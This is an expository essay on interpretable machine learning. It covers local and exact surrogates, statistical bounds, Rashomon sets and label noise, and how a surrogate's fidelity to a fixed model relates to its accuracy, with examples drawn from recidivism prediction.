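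1. Make many artificial cases by randomly changing the applicant's features.
2. Run f on each of them.
3. Give each artificial case x′ a weight that falls with its distance from the applicant, such as exp(−distance²/σ²).
4. Fit a simple model g, usually a linear one, by minimising the weighted squared difference between g(x′) and f(x′) plus a penalty for complexity.

The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. The width σ controls how quickly an artificial case's weight falls with distance. If σ is 1, a case at distance 1 gets a weight of 0.37 and one at distance 2 gets 0.02, so the second hardly affects the fit. If σ is 4, their weights are 0.94 and 0.78.

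For local surrogates, the trade-off between complexity and fidelity also involves coverage, the size of the region the surrogate describes. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) illustrated this with small artificial datasets in *Understanding surrogate explanations*. In one example, a global tree with seven leaves agreed with a black box on 92% of a grid of points. They argue that on a smaller region, a tree of the same size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could do equally well.

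The black box in Poyiadzi and colleagues' main experiment was a neural network that separated two interlocking half-moons. They drew 2,000 points from a circle around one case, fitted a logistic regression (a linear model for probabilities) to the network's predictions, and repeated this for circles of different sizes. The regression generally agreed more with the network as the circle shrank. The first feature's weight also changed from positive in the widest circle to negative in the narrower ones, so an analyst could tell the same person opposite things about that feature by choosing a different radius. On a medical dataset, models fitted to smaller regions could use fewer non-zero weights and agree with the black box equally well or better.

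This pattern is expected because a global surrogate can be reused in a smaller region, so the best local surrogate matches f at least as well there as the global one does. But the region may be harder to match than average. In the earlier example, a small square centred on the diagonal has the same pattern as the full square, so a two-leaf tree again agrees with f on only 75% of it. Well away from the diagonal, one leaf is enough for perfect agreement. Using a smaller region helps a linear surrogate match a smooth curved boundary, because a short section of a curve is closer to straight. It doesn't help a surrogate with the wrong kind of cuts, such as a tree with axis-aligned cuts at a diagonal boundary.

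Poyiadzi and colleagues doubt that an accurate explanation of a very small region would be of much use. A regulator who wanted to understand the whole model would need a great many such explanations, and the full set would be complex even if each explanation were simple.

Recent experiments with real data mostly follow the same pattern. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) compares three local methods on five datasets and three kinds of black box. The methods are LIME; its variant LEMON, which draws its artificial cases directly from the neighbourhood; and the paper's own HF-LIME, which samples as LEMON does but replaces the straight line with a chain of line segments. The paper measures the root-mean-square difference between the surrogate's and the black box's probabilities on 50,000 artificial cases.

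For a neural network trained on wine data, LEMON's error rose from 0.007 in the narrowest neighbourhood (σ = 0.1) to 0.339 in the widest (σ = 4), while HF-LIME's rose from 0.008 to 0.203. Over all the tests, HF-LIME's error was on average 32% lower than LEMON's. The two methods sample in the same way, so most of that difference presumably comes from HF-LIME's more flexible surrogate. Shrestha and colleagues say this surrogate is about as interpretable as a straight line, but they did not test this on readers.

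Some of their results show the opposite. For a naive Bayes classifier trained on breast cancer data, LEMON's error fell from 0.263 at σ = 1 to 0.001 at LIME's default width, about 4.2 for that dataset. This is likely because the classifier gives nearly the same probability almost everywhere in so large a region, so a constant matches it very well. A patient would learn very little from such a match about what would have changed the prediction.

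Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compared three surrogates within LIME on eight datasets, using a neural network with four hidden layers as the black box. Averaged over the datasets, the local R² was 0.51 for linear surrogates, 0.60 for decision trees and 0.75 for "neural decision trees", which replace a tree's sharp cuts with gradual ones and adjust them all together. On a set of California house prices, the linear surrogate reached only 0.30, compared with 0.89 for the tree. On house prices from Ames, Iowa, however, the linear surrogate reached 0.87, compared with 0.51 for the tree and 0.71 for the neural tree. More complex surrogates did better on the whole, but a linear one suited some datasets better.

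The neural trees were sometimes less consistent than the linear surrogates. When Bouyahia and Kalogeratos repeated the procedure with new random samples of handwritten digits, the similarity between the resulting explanations was 0.98 for the linear surrogate and 0.82 for the neural tree, where 1 would mean that the explanations always pointed in the same direction. They also maintain that a neural tree remains interpretable because one can trace a path through it, but with gradual cuts several leaves can contribute to one prediction, so a single path may not fully explain it. Some of the gain in fidelity may therefore come from giving up the simplicity that makes a surrogate useful. Whether an explanation with low fidelity does harm, however, depends on how it is used.

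### Exact copies: born-again trees

One kind of surrogate loses no fidelity. In 2020 Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer showed how to convert a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, into a single decision tree that gives the same prediction for every possible input. According to Vidal and Ferry, the method finds the smallest such tree. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) traces the name "born-again tree" to earlier work with the looser goal of finding the tree that best represents a given predictor for a given distribution of inputs.

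Exact copying is possible because an ensemble of ordinary trees is made of horizontal and vertical cuts. Together, all the thresholds in the ensemble divide the input space into boxes, and the ensemble's prediction is constant inside each box. Let N(R) be the smallest number of cuts that a tree needs to reproduce the ensemble in a region R. If the prediction is the same throughout R, then N(R) = 0. Otherwise:

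N(R) = 1 + the minimum, over all cuts of R, of N(left part) + N(right part)

A computer can solve this with dynamic programming, which solves small regions first and combines the answers, and it can skip cuts that provably cannot lead to the smallest tree. The work still grows quickly, since ten features with nine thresholds each produce ten billion boxes. Vidal and Schiffer proved that even checking whether a tree is equivalent to an ensemble is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

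Born-again trees reach 100% fidelity without breaking the fidelity ceiling, because the class G now includes trees of any size and so contains the ensemble's function. No tree in G can exactly copy a neural network with a diagonal boundary. For an ensemble, the trade-off remains because an exact copy can require a large tree.

That size can be very large. For example, an ensemble might consist of eleven tiny trees, each asking a different yes-or-no question about a defendant, and predict re-arrest if at least six answers are yes. A single tree that matches the ensemble exactly can stop only when six answers agree, so it needs 924 leaves. Reordering the questions doesn't help, because they are interchangeable. With 21 questions, the smallest exact tree has 705,432 leaves. The ensemble is a checklist that a clerk could apply by counting, so in this case the exact tree is much harder to read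 than the model it is supposed to explain.

Real ensembles are often easier to simplify, because their trees reuse the same few features. The method's inventors report that born-again trees are typically simpler than the original ensembles. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* warns, however, that a born-again tree can grow too large to interpret and that many of its regions contribute nothing to classifying the actual samples.

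Pruning can remove those regions, for example by deleting any cut that has no recorded cases on one side. The pruned tree still matches the ensemble on every recorded case, and it can't have more leaves than there are recorded cases. With records of 300 defendants, the 924-leaf tree would shrink to at most 300 leaves, and to far fewer if most people gave similar answers. But a new defendant with an unusual combination of answers may fall into a region that pruning removed, where the tree and the ensemble can disagree, so the pruned tree is an ordinary surrogate again rather than an exact copy.

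Vidal and Ferry describe ways to keep some of the guarantee. The builder can demand exact agreement only inside a chosen box, or only in regions that contain data. Another approach drops some of the ensemble's trees and reweights the rest. Whenever a search finds an input on which the smaller ensemble gives a different prediction, the method adds a new constraint. This would not shorten the eleven-question checklist, since each question can decide the result. A 2026 version by Akkerman and colleagues shrinks ensembles further by requiring agreement only on plausible inputs for which the original ensemble is confident. It therefore doesn't guarantee agreement for some people, including those near the decision boundary, who may have the most reason to ask for an explanation.

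## Learning from noisy labels: why a simple model may lose no accuracy

A surrogate must match one particular function, so it loses fidelity whenever its form cannot express that function. A model trained on outcomes needs only to predict future cases well, and limited, noisy training data do not reliably show which model will. Having fewer models to choose from can make it easier to choose a good one. Whether this makes up for excluding complicated models depends on how much data there is, how noisy it is and how well simple models can approximate complicated ones.

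### Approximation error and estimation error

In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) don't define interpretability, but assume that somebody has judged which models in a large class H are interpretable. These models form a smaller class G inside H. The learner picks the model with the fewest mistakes on the training data, either from H or from G. This comparison works whether the interpretable models are short trees, sparse linear models, or models that a simple surrogate matches well, and it works for any other restriction too.

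The error of the chosen model has three parts:

error = irreducible error + approximation error + estimation error

The irreducible error is the same for both classes. The approximation error of G is at least as high as that of H, because every model in G is also in H. The estimation error is usually lower for G, because a smaller class gives the learner fewer chances to pick a model that fits the training cases by luck. Restricting the choice to G therefore improves accuracy if the estimation error falls by more than the approximation error rises, and reduces accuracy if it falls by less. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between interpretability and accuracy is possible.

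The estimation error has an upper limit that is easy to derive. Let ε be the largest gap, over all models in the class, between a model's training error and its true error. Suppose g* is the best model in the class, but the learner picks ĝ because it has the lowest training error. The true error of ĝ is at most ε above its training error, which is no higher than the training error of g*, which in turn is at most ε above the true error of g*. So ĝ is at most 2ε worse than g*. For a finite class of |G| models and n independent training cases, a standard result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ:

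ε ≤ √( ln(2|G|/δ) / (2n) )

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.080 for a class of 10⁴ models and 0.191 for a class of 10³⁰. (A class of 10³⁰ is not unusually large, since there are about 2 × 10³¹ ways to write a tree with sixteen leaves on twenty yes-or-no features.) Doubling these numbers gives the limits on the estimation error:

| Training cases | 10⁴ models | 10³⁰ models | Difference |
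|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.161 | 0.381 | 0.221 |
| 10,000 | 0.051 | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| 100,000 | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.007 |

At 1,000 cases, the larger class has the better guarantee only if its best model is at least 22 percentage points more accurate than the smaller class's best model. With the 7,214 people in ProPublica's COMPAS file, the required gap is about eight points, and with a million cases it is less than one.

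These limits describe the worst case. Dziugaite and colleagues warn that a particular learner can do much better, for instance when most models in H make similar predictions on the data that occur in practice. The small class may then have little or no advantage in estimation, even with few cases.

Noise is one reason the limits are so high. If the labels have no noise and H contains the true function, the learner can discard any model that makes a training mistake. A model with a true error above ε makes no mistakes on n cases with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which gives a limit of ln(|H|/δ)/n on the error of the chosen model. For 10³⁰ models and 1,000 cases, that limit is 0.072, compared with 0.381 for noisy labels. It also falls in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that this faster rate can cancel the advantage of a small class that does not contain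 the true function. The faster rate often applies when someone trains on the outputs of a fixed model, because those outputs have no noise and a large enough class contains the fixed model.

Requiring a model to be simple can also make a good one harder to find. Consider rules that predict re-arrest if A or B or C is true, where each of the three is a list of conditions that must all hold. Such a rule is called a 3-term disjunctive normal form, or 3-term DNF. Even if some rule of this form classifies every case correctly, so that the restriction adds no approximation error, no algorithm can reliably find a good rule of this form in polynomial time unless RP = NP, a claim about randomised algorithms that few computer scientists believe.

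A learner can avoid the problem by giving up the simple form. The rule "(a and b) or c or d" is equivalent to "(a or c or d) and (b or c or d)", and every 3-term rule can be rewritten this way, as a list of three-way alternatives that must all hold. With twenty yes-or-no features there are 40 possible conditions and 64,000 ordered triples of them. The learner starts with all the triples and crosses out any that is false for somebody who was re-arrested, which is quick. But three lists of five conditions each can become 125 three-way alternatives, which are much harder to read than the original fifteen conditions. In this example, learning the longer form takes far less computation than learning the simple one, but its guarantee requires more data.

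The analysis assumes that someone decides, without looking at the training data, which models are interpretable. Analysts break this assumption when they fit several models and then decide which are interpretable. Dziugaite and colleagues also treat the judgement as a yes or no, which ignores differences between readers.

### Rashomon sets and the covering argument

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models with about the same minimum error. It comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2022), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, use the effect to argue that simple, accurate models often exist. For a class H and a margin θ, the Rashomon set is:

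all h in H with training error ≤ (lowest training error in H) + θ

The Rashomon ratio is the share of H that belongs to this set. If 50 of a million possible trees are within one percentage point of the best tree, the ratio for θ = 0.01 is 0.005%. The true Rashomon set uses the true error instead of the training error, but nobody can compute it.

The models in a Rashomon set can be very different. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained several kinds of model to predict loan defaults, and most were about equally accurate. Scrambling an external estimate of the applicant's risk raised the loss by 18% for the boosted trees but only 2% for logistic regression. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the loss by 3% for the boosted trees and 23% for logistic regression.

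The argument that some of these good models are simple has three premises:

- Every model in the Rashomon set of H has a simple model, a member of G, within a distance δ of it.
- The loss is smooth, so two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most Kδ, for some constant K.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to hold B separate balls, each containing every model in H within δ of its centre.

By the closeness premise, each ball contains a simple model. The balls do not overlap, so the Rashomon set contains at least B different simple models. These models also generalise well because they come from a small class.

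Closeness and smoothness are enough to show that some simple model has a loss within Kδ of the best. The size of the Rashomon set matters when simple models are so sparse that δ is large and an increase in loss of Kδ is unacceptable. There may then be no good simple model near the best one. But if the loss is nearly flat across a wide region of H, the Rashomon set may still contain a ball of radius δ elsewhere, which would include a simple model.

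A surrogate doesn't benefit from this, because its fidelity depends on the distance from the fixed model f to the nearest simple model. Good simple models far from f don't improve its fidelity.

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019), an earlier version of the work, illustrates how the argument can fail. If the simple models all lie in one part of H, the Rashomon set may lie elsewhere. If the loss is not smooth, every good model may be very close to a simple model without any simple model being good. The paper acknowledges that most of the conditions are hard to verify for the methods and datasets that people use in practice.

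Semenova and colleagues also give a version that is easier to calculate, in which G is a random sample from H. If r is the Rashomon ratio, each simple model has a probability of 1 − r of falling outside the Rashomon set, and the probability that all of them do is about (1 − r)^|G|. With 100,000 simple models, a ratio of 0.0053% is enough to guarantee with 99% probability that at least one is in the set. They admit that nobody would choose a simple class at random, but suggest that some simple classes may be spread through complex ones in a similar way.

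Measurements by Semenova and colleagues show that random sampling cannot explain why a simple model may lose no accuracy. On 38 public datasets, they estimated the Rashomon ratio for trees of depth seven, with a margin of five percentage points. The ratios they describe as large were around 10⁻³⁷%. At that ratio, the random-sample formula requires about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models, but there are only about 10¹⁴ ways to write an eight-leaf tree on twenty yes-or-no features. If small trees do well on such data, they must be far better than random members of the larger class. That is plausible, because most possible deep trees split on irrelevant features and make arbitrary predictions.

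In the experiment, on the datasets with the largest Rashomon ratios, five methods ranging from logistic regression to random forests had training results within about five points of each other and similar test results. Semenova and colleagues infer that when very different methods perform equally well, it is worth searching for a simple model. The earlier version also reports that on all 52 datasets it examined, training error first fell as the models became more complex, then stayed almost unchanged while the Rashomon ratio fell. The level of complexity at which the error stopped falling was often a good choice.

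But a margin of five percentage points is wide. In the corrected COMPAS data, predicting that nobody will be re-arrested is right 63.8% of the time. If the best model were right 68% of the time, this constant prediction would be in the Rashomon set. Being in the set is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful, unless the margin is small compared with the best model's improvement over a constant prediction.

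### The path from noise to simplicity

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) try to explain why Rashomon ratios are often large for data about people. They describe four steps that lead from label noise to simple models.

**Noise raises the variance of the loss.** Suppose a model is wrong about 10% of people, and noise then flips each label with 20% probability. The model is now wrong if it was wrong before and the label stayed the same (0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08), or if it was right and the label flipped (0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18), so its error rises to 0.26. The 0-1 loss on a single case has variance e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so the variance rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that more flipping always raises this variance for a model with an error below one half. They prove similar results for noise that affects some groups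 more than others and for noise near the decision boundary.

**Higher variance makes training results less reliable.** For every model in the true Rashomon set R, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error − training error ≤ (2/(3n)) ln(|R|/δ) + √( (2σ²/n) ln(|R|/δ) )

Here σ² is the largest variance of the loss among the models in R. With 10,000 models in the set, 1,000 training cases and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.055 if σ² is 0.09 and 0.077 if σ² is 0.19. An upper limit can rise without the actual gap rising, so this step also needs experimental evidence. When Semenova and colleagues added label noise to four real datasets, the gap between training and validation accuracy grew for trees of a fixed depth.

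If a complicated model does much worse on held-back cases than on the training data, analysts normally choose a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by choosing the depth of a decision tree with cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data. The best depth fell as they added noise.

**The simpler class has a larger Rashomon ratio.** Allowing trees one more level adds many new trees, most of them bad, so the total number of trees grows faster than the number of good ones. Across 19 datasets, Semenova and colleagues found that the ratio fell as trees got deeper or linear models used more features. By the covering argument, a high ratio in the simpler class suggests that an even simpler class may contain a good model.

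They also prove this last step for fully grown trees, under assumptions that they say usually hold in practice. One assumption is that every leaf of every tree in the Rashomon set classifies at least θn more training cases correctly than incorrectly, which is harder to satisfy when the data are noisy. If θ is 0.05, each of the eight leaves of a depth-three tree needs a surplus of 5% of the training cases. The total surplus is then at least 40%, so the tree can be wrong about at most 30% of the cases. COMPAS is wrong about 35% of the people in Broward County. If trees do no better there, the proof cannot cover depth-three trees when θ is 0.05, although it could when θ is 0.01. The measured ratios fell anyway, so the conclusion may also hold where the proof does not apply.

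The Rashomon ratio compares models only with the best in their own class, so a larger ratio does not by itself mean that a simple class is as accurate as a complicated one. If re-arrest were a coin toss, then with enough data nearly every model in any class would be in its Rashomon set, but none would predict better than chance. If the simpler class does at least as well as the complicated one on held-back cases, the analyst has direct evidence that simplicity did not reduce accuracy on that dataset.

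Semenova and colleagues also give a shorter argument for analysts who do not simplify the model class. They define pattern diversity as the average share of cases on which two sets of predictions from the Rashomon set differ, and prove that an upper limit on it rises with noise. With a margin of 0.01, the limit is 0.22 when the lowest training error is 0.10 and 0.41 when it is 0.26. In experiments on 12 datasets with up to 25% added noise, the number of trees in the Rashomon set grew on average, and diversity rose on most of the datasets.

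They acknowledge that their evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. They have no lower bound on diversity, and most of their results concern the 0-1 loss. With the exponential loss, which penalises confident mistakes very heavily, a single outlier could determine which models belong to the set.

### How much simpler?

Boner, Chen and colleagues, in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, calculate how much simpler the best model becomes. If L(g) is the error of model g before anyone flips labels, and ρ is the probability of a flip, then its error afterwards is:

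L_ρ(g) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ) L(g)

Label noise at rate ρ multiplies every model's error by 1 − 2ρ and then adds ρ. This leaves the ranking of the models unchanged but shrinks the differences between them. At ρ = 0.2, errors of 0.10 and 0.15 become 0.26 and 0.29. A margin of five percentage points on the noisy labels corresponds to 8.3 points on clean labels, so more models fall within it.

Now suppose the learner minimises L_ρ(g) + λR(g), where R(g) measures complexity, such as the number of leaves. Subtracting ρ and dividing by 1 − 2ρ shows that this is the same as minimising:

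L(g) + (λ/(1 − 2ρ)) R(g)

Noise therefore has the same effect as a higher penalty for complexity. If the penalty λ in CORELS is 0.01 per rule, an extra rule has to reduce the error by one percentage point when no labels are flipped. With 20% of labels flipped, it has to reduce the error measured against the original labels by 1.7 points, and with 40% flipped, by five points.

Boner and colleagues prove that the best model for the noisier labels is either as simple as the best model for the cleaner labels and as accurate on them, or simpler and less accurate on them. They also show that, under a condition they consider plausible for fairly noisy data, every model that enters the Rashomon set when noise is added is simpler than the best model for the cleaner labels.

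In experiments on recidivism and credit data, the best tree had fewer leaves as noise increased, much as the formula predicts. Accuracy on clean test cases barely changed, perhaps because the discarded leaves had fitted quirks of the training data. In slides about the work, Boner and colleagues list trees with four to ten leaves that match black-box accuracy on eight such datasets.

The loss of accuracy on cleaner labels can matter, depending on where the noise comes from. If clerks record 20% of outcomes wrongly, a model that is three points less accurate than another model on the recorded outcomes is five points less accurate at predicting what happened. But if the noise comes from chance events after a person's release, there is no cleaner outcome to predict, and the loss is only three points. Rudin and her co-authors mostly cite chance events, such as whether a released person finds a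 job, but they also cite clerical errors, for which the case for simplicity is weaker.

Noise also narrows the differences in quality between features. A common measure of a feature's quality is the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With 20% of labels flipped, a probability of 0.80 falls to about 0.68 and one of 0.60 falls to about 0.56, so the gap between the two features shrinks from 0.20 to about 0.12. Boner and colleagues show that more features then score nearly as well as the best one, which gives the analyst more ways to build a good tree.

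Their formula for λ assumes that every label is equally likely to flip, and it holds for the average over many random draws of the noise. With a small dataset, the best model for one draw may be different. They point out that one can sometimes treat uneven noise as a uniform part plus a remainder, but that this is not always realistic.

### Do simple models really cover complicated ones?

The covering argument works only if every good complicated model has a simple model close to it. Rudin and colleagues consider this reasonable because sparse trees cover deeper trees, trees can approximate any function, and every boosted ensemble of trees is equivalent to a single deeper tree. But the last two facts allow trees to be as large as necessary, and the argument requires trees small enough for people to read. In the 2019 version of the covering work, one result bounds the error of approximating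 a function of d inputs with N constant pieces, and the bound falls only in proportion to N^(−1/d). With ten inputs, halving the bound takes 1,024 times as many pieces.

Suppose the eleven-question checklist that required a tree of 924 leaves determines who is re-arrested, except that some outcomes are then flipped at random. A person is re-arrested if at least six answers are yes, and each answer is equally likely to be yes or no. A tree that asks three of the questions and follows the majority agrees with the checklist 69% of the time, so without noise the tree is wrong 31% of the time and the checklist is never wrong. With 20% of outcomes flipped, the tree is wrong 39% of the time and the checklist 20%. The gap has shrunk from 31 points to 19, but it falls to five points only when 42% of outcomes are flipped. Noise therefore reduces the accuracy lost by using a simple model but doesn't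 eliminate the loss, and a very noisy problem can still have a pattern that small trees miss.

But the checklist is simple. A scoring system that gives one point for each yes represents it exactly, just as a linear rule with two weights represents the diagonal that no finite tree can represent exactly. An analyst who tries several simple forms is much more likely to find one that works.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, makes a similar point about what counts as simple. Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict, which he called the Occam dilemma. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict because his simple models were linear models and trees from CART, a greedy tree-growing method he helped develop in 1984. In a linear model, the score must rise or fall with age at a constant rate, but the risk of re-offending falls with age and then levels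 off. An additive model can follow that curve. CART chooses splits by rules of thumb, so a poor CART tree does not rule out a good tree of the same size.

Rudin counts as simple any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as an additive model or an optimised tree. This makes the covering premise much more plausible than it would be with linear models alone. It also makes Rudin's conclusion more modest than "the Rashomon effect nullifies the Occam dilemma" might suggest. Rudin states two conditions for this conclusion, that there is enough noise to produce many good models and that the simple class can represent the complicated one well enough. As the checklist shows, noise does not guarantee the second condition.

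### Do complicated models have to overfit?

Noise favours simple models by making complicated ones overfit, meaning that they learn quirks of the training data that don't recur. But there are ways to prevent this. In a random forest, for example, much of the overfitting of individual trees cancels out. Semenova, Rudin and Parr themselves mention neural networks that fit their training data perfectly and still generalise, for reasons researchers are still trying to establish. The size of a model class is therefore a poor guide to how badly a well-tuned method will overfit.

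An analyst who simplifies a model because the data are noisy may still not end up with a readable one. When Semenova and colleagues added noise to data for gradient boosting, cross-validation chose fewer trees. But going from, say, 200 trees to 80 would still leave a model that nobody could follow. Overfitting gives analysts a reason to simplify until performance on new cases stops improving. To simplify further, until the model is readable, they need evidence that doing so would reduce performance only slightly.

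More data weaken the estimation argument further. As the number of cases grows, the error of the chosen model approaches the best error in its class, if the class is not too flexible (its VC dimension is finite). Because H contains G, the larger class cannot do worse in the long run. Label noise only delays this result. With 20% of labels flipped, the differences between models shrink to 0.6 of their original size. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of cases, so the analyst needs roughly 2.8 times as many cases (1/0.6²) to detect the same difference. With 40% flipped, the analyst needs about 25 times as many.

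A court system with a few thousand records may therefore gain accuracy by restricting itself to simple models, but a lender with ten million loan records probably won't. For the lender, the case for a simple model depends on low approximation error, which means that some simple model predicts almost as well as the available inputs allow.

In *The Marriage of Noise and Simplicity*, Rudin says that adding complexity often doesn't work and in many cases "simply cannot work". Added complexity can't improve accuracy once a simple model has reached the irreducible error, but nobody can observe that error directly. When many different methods perform equally well, this suggests that they have reached it, although they could all be missing the same pattern.

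### Noisy and non-noisy problems

Rudin's 2025 essay divides prediction problems into two kinds. In a non-noisy problem, the inputs determine the label, as when the label is whether a photograph contains a chair. In a noisy problem, cases with the same inputs can have different outcomes, as with re-arrest, loan default and many medical predictions. Rudin believes that researchers misunderstood the accuracy-interpretability trade-off partly because many of them worked on non-noisy problems such as computer vision, where very complicated neural networks now dominate. Rudin says such networks "haven't made a dent" on noisy problems.

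Rudin learned this from work on New York City's power grid that began in 2007. The task was to predict manhole fires and explosions from dispatchers' typed notes and electrical records going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines, two more complicated methods, did no better than logistic regression. But the power engineers could understand the logistic models and point out errors in the data, and their corrections improved the predictions. Theories that hold the dataset fixed leave out this benefit of a readable model.

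Many models can also do well on data with little noise. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that almost any method classifies well because the digits are far apart in the input space. But they say Rashomon sets can be extremely small when a complicated function generates the labels without noise. They use this to explain why approximating an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, while learning from real, noisy labels does not. They refer to earlier work by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who use "interpretability" and "explainability" in the opposite senses.

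The explanation is right about the fixed model, but "does not" is too strong for noisy labels. A simple model's accuracy depends on the underlying pattern as well as the noise. For example, language models are usually trained to predict the next word, which the preceding text rarely determines. This task is noisy in Rudin's sense, although Rudin classes language processing as non-noisy. Very large networks still do far better at it than simple models because the underlying pattern is so complicated.

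Noise depends on which inputs are available, so even matching a fixed model can be a noisy problem. It probably is for outsiders who try to match COMPAS using only the public data.

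## What a disagreement with the fixed model costs in accuracy

If a surrogate agrees with COMPAS on 80% of defendants, we still don't know how well it predicts re-arrest, because that depends on how often COMPAS is right about the other 20%. For yes-or-no outcomes, a short formula relates a surrogate's fidelity to its accuracy.

### The identity

Let e(x) be the chance that the fixed model f is wrong about a person with inputs x. It covers both label noise and mistakes that a better model would avoid. The difference between the error of g and the error of f at x is:

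- where g agrees with f: e(x) − e(x) = 0
- where g disagrees with f: (1 − e(x)) − e(x) = 1 − 2e(x)

The second line holds because there are only two possible answers, so when the models disagree, g is wrong exactly when f is right. Averaging over all inputs gives:

error(g) − error(f) = average of (1 − 2e(x)) × D(x)

Here D(x) is 1 where g and f disagree and 0 elsewhere. The weight 1 − 2e(x) is the expected loss in accuracy from a disagreement at x. It is 1 where f is always right, 0 where f is right half the time, and −1 where f is always wrong. The accuracy of a surrogate with 95% fidelity is therefore within five percentage points of f's, above or below. Low fidelity does not imply low accuracy, because the disagreements may occur where the weight is small.

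COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, so its average e(x) is 0.35. If a surrogate with 80% fidelity disagreed with it about a random fifth of defendants, the surrogate would lose 0.30 × 20 = 6 points of accuracy. But many of the disagreements would probably involve people with scores of 4 or 5, on either side of the cutoff, whose outcomes are harder to predict. If COMPAS were wrong about 45% of the defendants on whom they disagreed, the loss would be 2 points.

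An analyst who has the outcomes can calculate the loss without estimating e(x). The loss is the number of disagreements where f was right, minus the number where f was wrong, divided by the total number of cases. With three or more possible answers, the loss can be larger than the identity implies, because both models can be wrong when they disagree.

The identity follows from an earlier formula in *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011), which gives the error on labels when each correct label is flipped with a probability that depends on the inputs. Treating f's outputs as the correct labels and e(x) as the probability of a flip gives the identity. Manwani and Sastry assume that this probability is always below one half, but the formula does not need that assumption. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) uses the special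 case in which f is the best possible classifier. Then e(x) never exceeds one half, since otherwise the opposite answer would be better, so no disagreement can improve accuracy.

### How noise changes the price

If f is perfect and the outcomes have no noise, e(x) is zero everywhere and each point of lost fidelity lowers accuracy by one point.

Now suppose that f errs only because noise flips each label with probability ρ. Then e(x) = ρ, and the loss of accuracy is 1 − 2ρ times the loss of fidelity. With ρ = 0.2, this factor reduced the gap between the three-question tree and the eleven-question checklist from 31 points to 19.

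When noise is uneven, the location of the disagreements matters as well as their number. Manwani and Sastry give an example with sixteen equally common points and a curved boundary that classifies all of them correctly. One straight line disagrees with the curve at two points and another at four, so their fidelities are 87.5% and 75%. Both lines disagree with the curve at one of these points. At the first line's other point, noise flips the label 12.5% of the time, so the disagreement has a weight of 0.75. At each of the second line's other three points, noise flips the label 40% of the time, so these disagreements have a total weight of 0.6. The less faithful line therefore predicts the noisy labels better, by about 0.9 percentage points, even though the curve is the best possible predictor.

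Disagreeing with the fixed model f improves accuracy only where f is wrong more than half the time. Noise alone cannot make a model wrong that often if the model always predicts the likelier outcome, so f must be making a mistake there that a better model could avoid.

### An example with four cells

Suppose two yes-or-no features, x1 and x2, divide people into four equally common groups. The fixed model f predicts "yes" if x1 or x2 is 1. The simple class G contains the rules that use at most one feature. When x1 is 0, f's prediction depends on x2, so a rule that looks only at x1 must disagree with f in one of the two groups where x1 is 0. The same holds for x2. Fidelity is therefore at most 75%, and three rules reach it: "predict x1", "predict x2" and "always yes".

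Consider three versions of the outcomes:

- (a) The outcome always equals f's prediction.
- (b) The chance that y = 1 is 0.10 at (0,0), 0.55 at (0,1), and 0.90 at (1,0) and (1,1).
- (c) The chances are the same as in (b), except that the chance at (0,1) is 0.45.

| Rule | Disagrees with f at | Fidelity | Error in (a) | Error in (b) | Error in (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | nowhere | 100% | 0% | 18.75% | 21.25% |
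| x1 | (0,1) | 75% | 25% | 21.25% | 18.75% |
| x2 | (1,0) | 75% | 25% | 38.75% | 41.25% |
| Always yes | (0,0) | 75% | 25% | 38.75% | 41.25% |

In (a), every simple rule loses the full 25 points. In (b), f is wrong 45% of the time at (0,1) and 10% of the time in each of the other three cells, so its average error is 18.75%. The rule x1 is wrong 55% of the time at (0,1) and has the same error as f in the other cells, so its average error is 21.25%. The identity gives the same 2.5-point difference: (1 − 2 × 0.45)/4 = 0.025. In (c), f is wrong more often than not at (0,1), so the weight is negative and x1 is 2.5 points more accurate than f.

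An analyst who sees only f's yes-or-no outputs cannot tell which of the three simple rules is best, however many times they run f. All three have 75% fidelity, but in (b) x2 is 17.5 points less accurate than x1. (If f also outputs probabilities, these may break the tie.) With outcomes for a random sample of 100 people, the analyst would see x1 make fewer mistakes than x2 about 99% of the time.

Outcomes help much less in deciding between x1 and f. An analyst would need about 1,600 outcomes for the 2.5-point difference in (b) to be twice its standard error. With a few hundred, the analyst could not reliably tell (b) from (c), and so could not say whether simplifying f had reduced or improved accuracy.

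Disagreements can also have little effect on accuracy when there is no noise. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the same four cells, but the outcome is always "yes" at (0,1) and (1,0) and always "no" at the other two. The "x1 or x2" rule is wrong only at (1,1). A rule that predicts "yes" only at (0,1) is wrong only at (1,0). Both are 75% accurate, yet they disagree about half of the people. One disputed cell has a weight of 1 and the other −1, so their effects on accuracy cancel.

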